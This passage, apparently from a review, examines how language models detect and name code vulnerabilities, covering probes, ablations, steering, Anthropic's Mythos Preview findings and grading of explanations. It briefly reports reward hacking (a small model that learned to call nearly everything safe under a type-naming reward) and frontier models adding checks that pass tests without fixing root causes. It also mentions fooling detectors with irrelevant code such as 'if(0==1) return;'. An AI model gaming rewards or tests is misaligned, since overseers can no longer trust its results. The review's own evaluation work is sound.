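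| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Attention head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The first row is 100% because this test used only functions that the model had classified correctly. The study doesn't report how many there were, but the percentages fit 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions, so the drop from 100% to 6% would be from 83 vulnerable functions to 5. If these were all the functions the model classified correctly, it had identified only 35% of the 236 vulnerable functions.

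One of the ablations counts against the researchers' account. Head 2 in layer 0 is one of their five safety detectors. If the model called code vulnerable whenever these detectors stayed inactive, switching this head off should mainly have made it flag safe functions. Instead, it got only 5% of the safe functions wrong but stopped flagging 38% of the vulnerable ones. The study gives no ablation result for the top-ranked head.

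Removing layer 11 also seems to have done more than disable a vulnerability detector. By the same counts, the model flagged 5 of the 83 vulnerable functions (6%) and got 78 of the 222 safe ones wrong (35%). If it answered "vulnerable" in those 78 cases, it flagged safe functions at a higher rate than vulnerable ones, as a badly disrupted model might well do.

The most specific finding concerns the 20 neurons that Al Atiiq and colleagues chose because they were more active for vulnerable functions. Switching them off removed about half of the model's correct detections, but the study reports no comparison with 20 random neurons from the same layer. The researchers selected neurons by the raw difference in activation, which favours neurons with large values, and removing large values is likely to disturb a model more. The comparison should therefore use many random sets of 20 neurons with similar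 average activations.

It should also include the model's false alarms (14, if the counts above are right). If the model also stopped flagging half of those, the 20 neurons would encode a general tendency to answer "vulnerable" regardless of the code.

The study also concludes that detection uses only 16% of the model's capacity. This figure comes from tracing one buffer overflow, where 1,597 of 9,944 nodes were active, so it may not hold for other functions.

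One prediction of the safety-detector account can be tested without access to the model's internals. Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the model call vulnerable code safe by adding irrelevant checks. Das and colleagues added the condition `if(0==1) return;` to code and saw a similar effect on two specialised detectors, but nobody appears to have tried this on Gemma-2-2b.

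### Steering along an internal direction

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. If a probe's weights w point in a direction that the model uses to represent vulnerability, adding w should make the model more likely to answer "vulnerable", and subtracting w should make it less likely. Neither Cichoń and Dmitruk nor Reva's developers tested this, so their results show only what information a probe can extract from the activations.

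In a related intervention, Al Atiiq and colleagues added the average activations of safe functions while the model processed vulnerable ones. At layer 14, this changed more than 45% of the verdicts to "safe", while changing verdicts to "vulnerable" required a much stronger intervention. The study does not report a comparison with a random vector of the same size. By the counts above, Gemma-2-2b called about 79% of all functions safe, so a random disturbance might also have moved it towards that answer. *Steering Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), cited in *SAGE* (2026), also appears to apply steering to verdicts.

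Most of the other evidence comes from models that write code. When Yu and colleagues added their probe directions while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was writing programs, the share of programs that passed a security check rose from 76.8% to 84.3%. When they reversed the directions to make the code less secure, the share still rose, to 80.4%. In the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, steering towards security changed the share by half a percentage point or less.

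If the model used these directions to represent security, reversing them should have made its code less secure. However, the comparison is inexact because Yu and colleagues steered towards security only when a probe detected a risk, but applied the reversed directions for all weakness types at every step. Some of the reversed directions may have cancelled each other out. Their largest improvement, 8.9 points, came from a separately trained neural network, so it is not evidence about the probe directions.

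Yan and Yao got a clearer result by choosing which heads to steer. Without steering, 54.9% of the programs that Llama wrote for one group of tasks allowed cross-site scripting. Steering the 32 most influential heads reduced this to 17.6%, while steering the 32 heads with the most accurate probes reduced it only to 52.9%. For unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, the two methods reduced the rate by similar amounts, from 64.7% to 19.6% and 23.5%. Each figure comes from 51 tasks, and the researchers chose the best settings on those same tasks, so the reported reductions are probably too large.

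### What a study of naming types would have to measure

The verdict experiments above concern whether code is vulnerable. Researchers would need different measurements to find out how a model names the type of weakness, because surface cues make the type easy to read from the activations. For example, a probe could distinguish SQL injection from a buffer overflow just by detecting SQL.

In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in models' activations that represent particular kinds of vulnerability, such as improper input validation and memory errors. They calculated each direction by subtracting the average activations for insecure code from those for matching secure code. They conclude that the models can distinguish these kinds internally. Using matched code should remove much of the effect of what the code is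 about, but each direction may still reflect the usual fix, such as a parameterised query for one kind and a bounds check for another.

Wiryadi's probes worked on weakness types that were absent from their training data, so the information they use is common to many types. Such information could help a model detect a vulnerability, but not name its type.

Results should also be reported separately for each type of weakness. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) used probes to predict, before a model had written any code, whether that code would both work and be secure. They measured the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC averaged 0.753 for weaknesses in input handling and 0.674 for those that come from a single unsafe choice, such as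 a weak algorithm.

#### Choosing the cases and the outcome

A study of how a model names weaknesses should begin with functions for which the model names the right type of weakness and stops naming it once the code is fixed, because otherwise there is no successful recognition to explain.

The outcome measure should compare two weakness types from the same candidate set. For the bookshop function, the researchers could take the log-probability of "SQL injection" minus that of "hard-coded password". CWE numbers are awkward because a model may split them into several tokens, and CWE-89 and CWE-798 begin the same way. It is simpler to list the types as lettered options in random order and compare the probabilities of the letters.

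The four versions of the bookshop function, with and without the database names and with and without the flaw, would help to separate surface cues from what the code does. Researchers could write many such sets, train a probe to detect the flaw in the versions with database names, and test it on the versions with neutral names from other sets. A probe that had learned particular names should fail this test. To be convincing, a probe should also beat a word-count classifier trained on the same programs and have high selectivity.

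#### Moving the flaw without moving the cue

To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can run it on the repaired function and replace its activations at the query line with those from a run on the vulnerable function. The two versions should have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up.

If D is the difference in log-probability between the two types, the share of the flaw's effect that the copied activations carry is:

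(D after copying − D for the fix) / (D for the vulnerable version − D for the fix)

Suppose D is 3 for the vulnerable version and −1 for the fix, and copying the activations raises the fix's D to 2. The copied activations then account for 75% of the effect. Repeating the experiment with a version that differs only in its names would show how much the names contribute.

An even better test would target a step in the reasoning. A model that follows the data has to represent that `title` comes from a visitor. Researchers could look for this representation by comparing the model's activations on functions that read the title from a web request with those on functions that take it from a fixed list. They could then change only that representation and see whether the model stops naming SQL injection. If the model were only reacting to a plus sign next to `SELECT`, its answer should stay the same.

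Each intervention needs a comparison with a random change of the same size and a test on unrelated programs. If a change makes the model report SQL injection as often in a file-handling program as in a database program, it has made the model generally more likely to give that answer, which is not evidence that the model recognises the weakness.

These experiments require access to activations, which companies generally do not provide for their closed models. They are also harder to run on models that reason at length before answering, because the written reasoning can carry information from one step to the next. If a model has already written "the title is user input", changing the activations at `title` may have no effect unless researchers also edit that sentence.

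## What confirmed discoveries by current models show

In 2026, language models found many real flaws in widely used software, even though similar models did poorly on patched pairs. In most paired tests, the model had to judge code by reading it. The models that made the discoveries worked as agents that could open files, run programs and use the results to decide what to do next.

In February, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 search open-source code in an isolated environment. The model found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In April, the company started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to help them secure their software. SecurityWeek noted that Mozilla reported 271 Firefox vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview.

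*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. Epoch AI warns that higher spending may explain some of the increase, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

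### Why surface cues are not enough to prove a flaw

A model can guess that code has a weakness, but proving it requires an input that triggers the weakness. In the bookshop function, the word `SELECT` is enough to suggest SQL injection. To prove it, the model must find a book title that makes the database do something other than look up a price. Finding one depends on how the program inserts the title into the query, and no such title exists for the repaired function.

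In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, the model has to make a program crash, and the crash counts only if the patched version does not crash as well. According to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Epoch AI explains that the model receives a description of each vulnerability, so the benchmark measures whether a model can trigger a flaw it has been told about, although Anthropic describes this as finding vulnerabilities.

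A crash does not prove that the model understood the code. Fuzzers find crashes without understanding code, by feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and an agent could succeed partly in the same way. That is less plausible for software that people have already fuzzed heavily, and Mythos Preview found subtle bugs that had survived years of intensive testing.

It is also less plausible for flaws that cause no crash. Anthropic's public dashboard lists about 95 CVE records from its searches (Anthropic, 2026). About 70% concern memory or integer errors, which often show up as crashes. The others include missing permission checks, three SQL injections and flaws involving forged signatures. To prove one of these, an agent has to know what the program should have refused to do.

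Maintainers can also judge a finding by what the program is supposed to do. In May 2026, a Mythos scan of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and his security team accepted only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug.

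### How many reports held up

The dashboard gives these totals for November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms accepted 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Since they try to reproduce each issue, this is good evidence that most of those findings are real. But they reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritises the most severe ones, so the rate may not apply to the rest. The share of all candidates that are real could be from 16% to 99%, depending on how many of the other 31,590 are.

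The 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). That makes it a poor measure of how useful the reports are, but a reasonable one of whether the model recognised something real. The model's severity ratings were less reliable. In May, Anthropic reported that outside reviewers had examined 1,752 findings the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed 90.6% as real but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4%.

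*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a more critical count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Of the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, only 217 were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers, 193 were awaiting disclosure, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 were withdrawn. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the dashboard's figure of 629 is higher because it counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whatever its status in the ledger.

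Maintainers need time to check and repair each flaw, so a low number of fixes does not mean that the reports were wrong. The duplicates are not evidence of false reports either. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of one of its own findings, which contradicts the suggestion in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that other people found these flaws first. However, not all the remaining entries are confirmed flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside check.

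Results for individual projects and companies were often below 94%. By November, curl's developers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirming six (24%) as low-severity vulnerabilities and rejecting the other 19, according to VulnCheck. However, curl is an unusually hard case because earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. Palo Alto Networks, which used Mythos and other models, saw about 30% false positives across its products, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell as the company adapted the models to its environment.

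None of these figures gives recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed.

### What an agent can do that a single judgement cannot

An agent can look for facts outside the function. In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) measured how much this helps when the agent can read files but not run code. They collected 100 vulnerable Python functions, each paired with its fixed version, and the complete projects they came from. A main model formed a hypothesis about a possible flaw, and a smaller model searched the project for evidence. The share of pairs judged correctly rose from 19–26% to 30–42%, depending on the main model (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 or GLM-4.7).

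In one example, a function calls `require_permission` before it publishes a draft. The call looks like a safeguard, but it does not specify which draft the user wants to publish. Other files show that similar functions do pass the draft to the check, and that the default rule allows any user to publish. A reader needs those facts to see that the check does not protect the draft.

An agent can also try many times. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, had models judge each vulnerable function and its fixed version eight times, with some surrounding code. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right about both versions in 22.5% of attempts, but for 42.1% of the pairs it was right about both in at least one attempt. The extra successes are useful only if the agent can tell which attempt was right. It can often do this by running the code and discarding any suspected weakness that it fails to trigger.

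An invented example shows how much this filter can improve a weak guesser's reports. Suppose surface cues lead an agent to 1,000 suspicious places, of which 10 contain a real flaw. The agent triggers eight of the real flaws and wrongly accepts one harmless crash. It reports nine findings, of which eight (89%) are real, although only 1% of its first guesses were right.

A high share of valid reports is therefore evidence about the whole process. The agent may have used surface cues to decide where to look, then confirmed the flaws by running the code. It may still have needed some understanding of the code to build an input that triggers a flaw, but the share of valid reports does not show how much.

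Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview produces few false positives partly because it is so good at writing exploits, which are working attacks that show a flaw is real. But Axios reported that the security company XBOW found the model "less powerful" at validating exploits.

The May scan of curl relied on reading the code instead. According to the scan report that Stenberg quotes, several copies of a model read files in parallel, and the main session then checked every candidate against the source code. The scan also used a list of curl's past vulnerabilities to look for variants, so resemblance to known flaws helped guide the search. Curl's documentation showed that the three false positives were not vulnerabilities, so running the code might not have prevented them.

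### Known flaws in isolated functions

To test how much of the difficulty lies in finding the vulnerable code, the security company AISLE isolated the code behind flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview and gave it to small open models. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters, detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. But AISLE acknowledges that the models received the vulnerable function directly, often with hints about what to consider. Recognising a flaw in a function that someone has already picked out is far easier than finding it in an entire operating system.

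The models did much worse on the fixed version of the FreeBSD function. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 18 correct answers out of 18 for the vulnerable version, but 12 false alarms out of 18 for the fixed one. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives a net score of 33 points, based on a single pair of functions. Only GPT-OSS-120b correctly judged the fixed function safe in all three of its runs. According to a summary of AISLE's results, other models claimed that a negative number could get past the new check, although the variable cannot be negative.

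AISLE also tested models on a Java program that looks as if it contains SQL injection but does not. The program puts a visitor's input in a list, removes an item and then reads back a fixed piece of text, so the input never reaches the query. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b traced this correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most of the GPT-4 and GPT-5 models wrongly concluded that the query used the visitor's input. This shows that otherwise strong models could report SQL injection in code that had only its surface cues. One program cannot establish which models are better in general, and newer ones may do better.

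### Grading the explanation as well as the verdict

Running the code can show that a flaw is real, but not whether the model explained it correctly. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) treats checking the flaw and checking the explanation as separate steps. Several studies have graded explanations by comparing them with the known cause of each flaw.

Lu and colleagues did this for their ten models on 114 real vulnerabilities and their fixes, again with GPT-5 as the grader. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`. The real flaw was a call to `strncpy`, which the model had described as "good practice".

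Across all models and two prompts, 2,394 of 4,560 verdicts (52.5%) were correct, barely better than guessing. In 725 of the correct cases (30.3%), the explanation gave the wrong cause. This share is probably higher among correctly flagged functions, because the 2,394 also include correct "safe" verdicts, where there is no flaw to misidentify.

Grading models' explanations as well as their verdicts widened the gap between strong and weak models. Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but identified the cause of fewer than 10%. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores of only about 60–65% on their verdicts, close to the 62% or so that flagging 80% of functions at random would give on a balanced test. When the cause also had to be right, these three still scored 29–50%. The stronger models also misidentified causes, and with the simpler prompt Grok 4 gave the wrong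 cause for 30.5% of its correct verdicts.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the model named the right weakness type. Qwen3-4B, a small model, correctly judged code to be vulnerable in 138 of 400 answers. Only 16 of those 138 named the right CWE type or one directly above or below it in the hierarchy, and nine of the 16 gave an unrelated cause. About eight of the 122 answers with the wrong type described the right cause. For this model, a correct type was therefore weak evidence that it had understood the flaw, though a wrong type did not rule that out.

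Larger models did better when Li and colleagues graded them on whether they identified the cause of a weakness. Qwen3-4B was right about both versions of a pair in 7.5% of attempts, compared with 22.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Training Qwen3-4B with rewards for finding the right cause raised its score to 21.1%. When the researchers rewarded it for naming the right type of weakness instead, it soon learned to call nearly everything safe. Rewarding it only for correct verdicts made it worse than before, which they attribute to rewarding lucky guesses.

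Giving models more context does not necessarily prevent flawed explanations. In Sun and Meng's experiment, 26% to 55% of correct "vulnerable" verdicts had flawed explanations, a range that covers models with and without access to the rest of the project. Their strict grading counted a plausible but different flaw as wrong. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), by contrast, human graders gave Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations full marks in 93.6% of evaluations. The studies used different models, code and grading rules, so neither figure can be generalised to all current models.

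Surface cues can also mislead the grader. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 of 400 answers, mostly because they named the right weakness type, or a similar one, even though the explanation was wrong. GPT-OSS-120B made one error on the same answers. Anyone using a model as a grader should check a sample by hand, including answers with the right type but the wrong cause.

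Repairs are another test of whether a model has understood a flaw. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complex vulnerabilities. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the program's other behaviour unchanged. They often added checks that passed the tests, which run the code, but did not address the root cause. These failures don't show that the models had relied on surface cues, because writing a good repair is harder than recognising a flaw.

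### Why the discoveries do not test naming in one pass

The discoveries make it unlikely that the strongest models, when working as agents, rely on surface cues alone. But they do not show how well the same models would name a weakness type after reading a function once, without tools.

An agent that runs code may not have to work out the type of weakness itself, because tools that detect memory errors while a program runs print the kind of error, such as "heap-buffer-overflow". Several titles on Anthropic's dashboard have this form, and some give one of such a tool's own source files as the location. In those cases, the name of the weakness may have come from the tool's output.

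The dashboard also does not show the model's first guess. Anthropic may change a finding's type after publication. Anyone can download an earlier record of a published finding's details and compare the two labels, but the model had already investigated the flaw by the time that record was made. A fair test of naming would also have to count wrong guesses, and the published findings omit those that the agent or its reviewers discarded.

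Stenberg observed that AI tools find new instances of familiar kinds of error and that none had yet reported a new kind to curl. This is equally consistent with models searching for patterns they know from training and then checking the details, and with models carefully tracing data through the code. Most human researchers also find familiar kinds of error, because most flaws are of those kinds.
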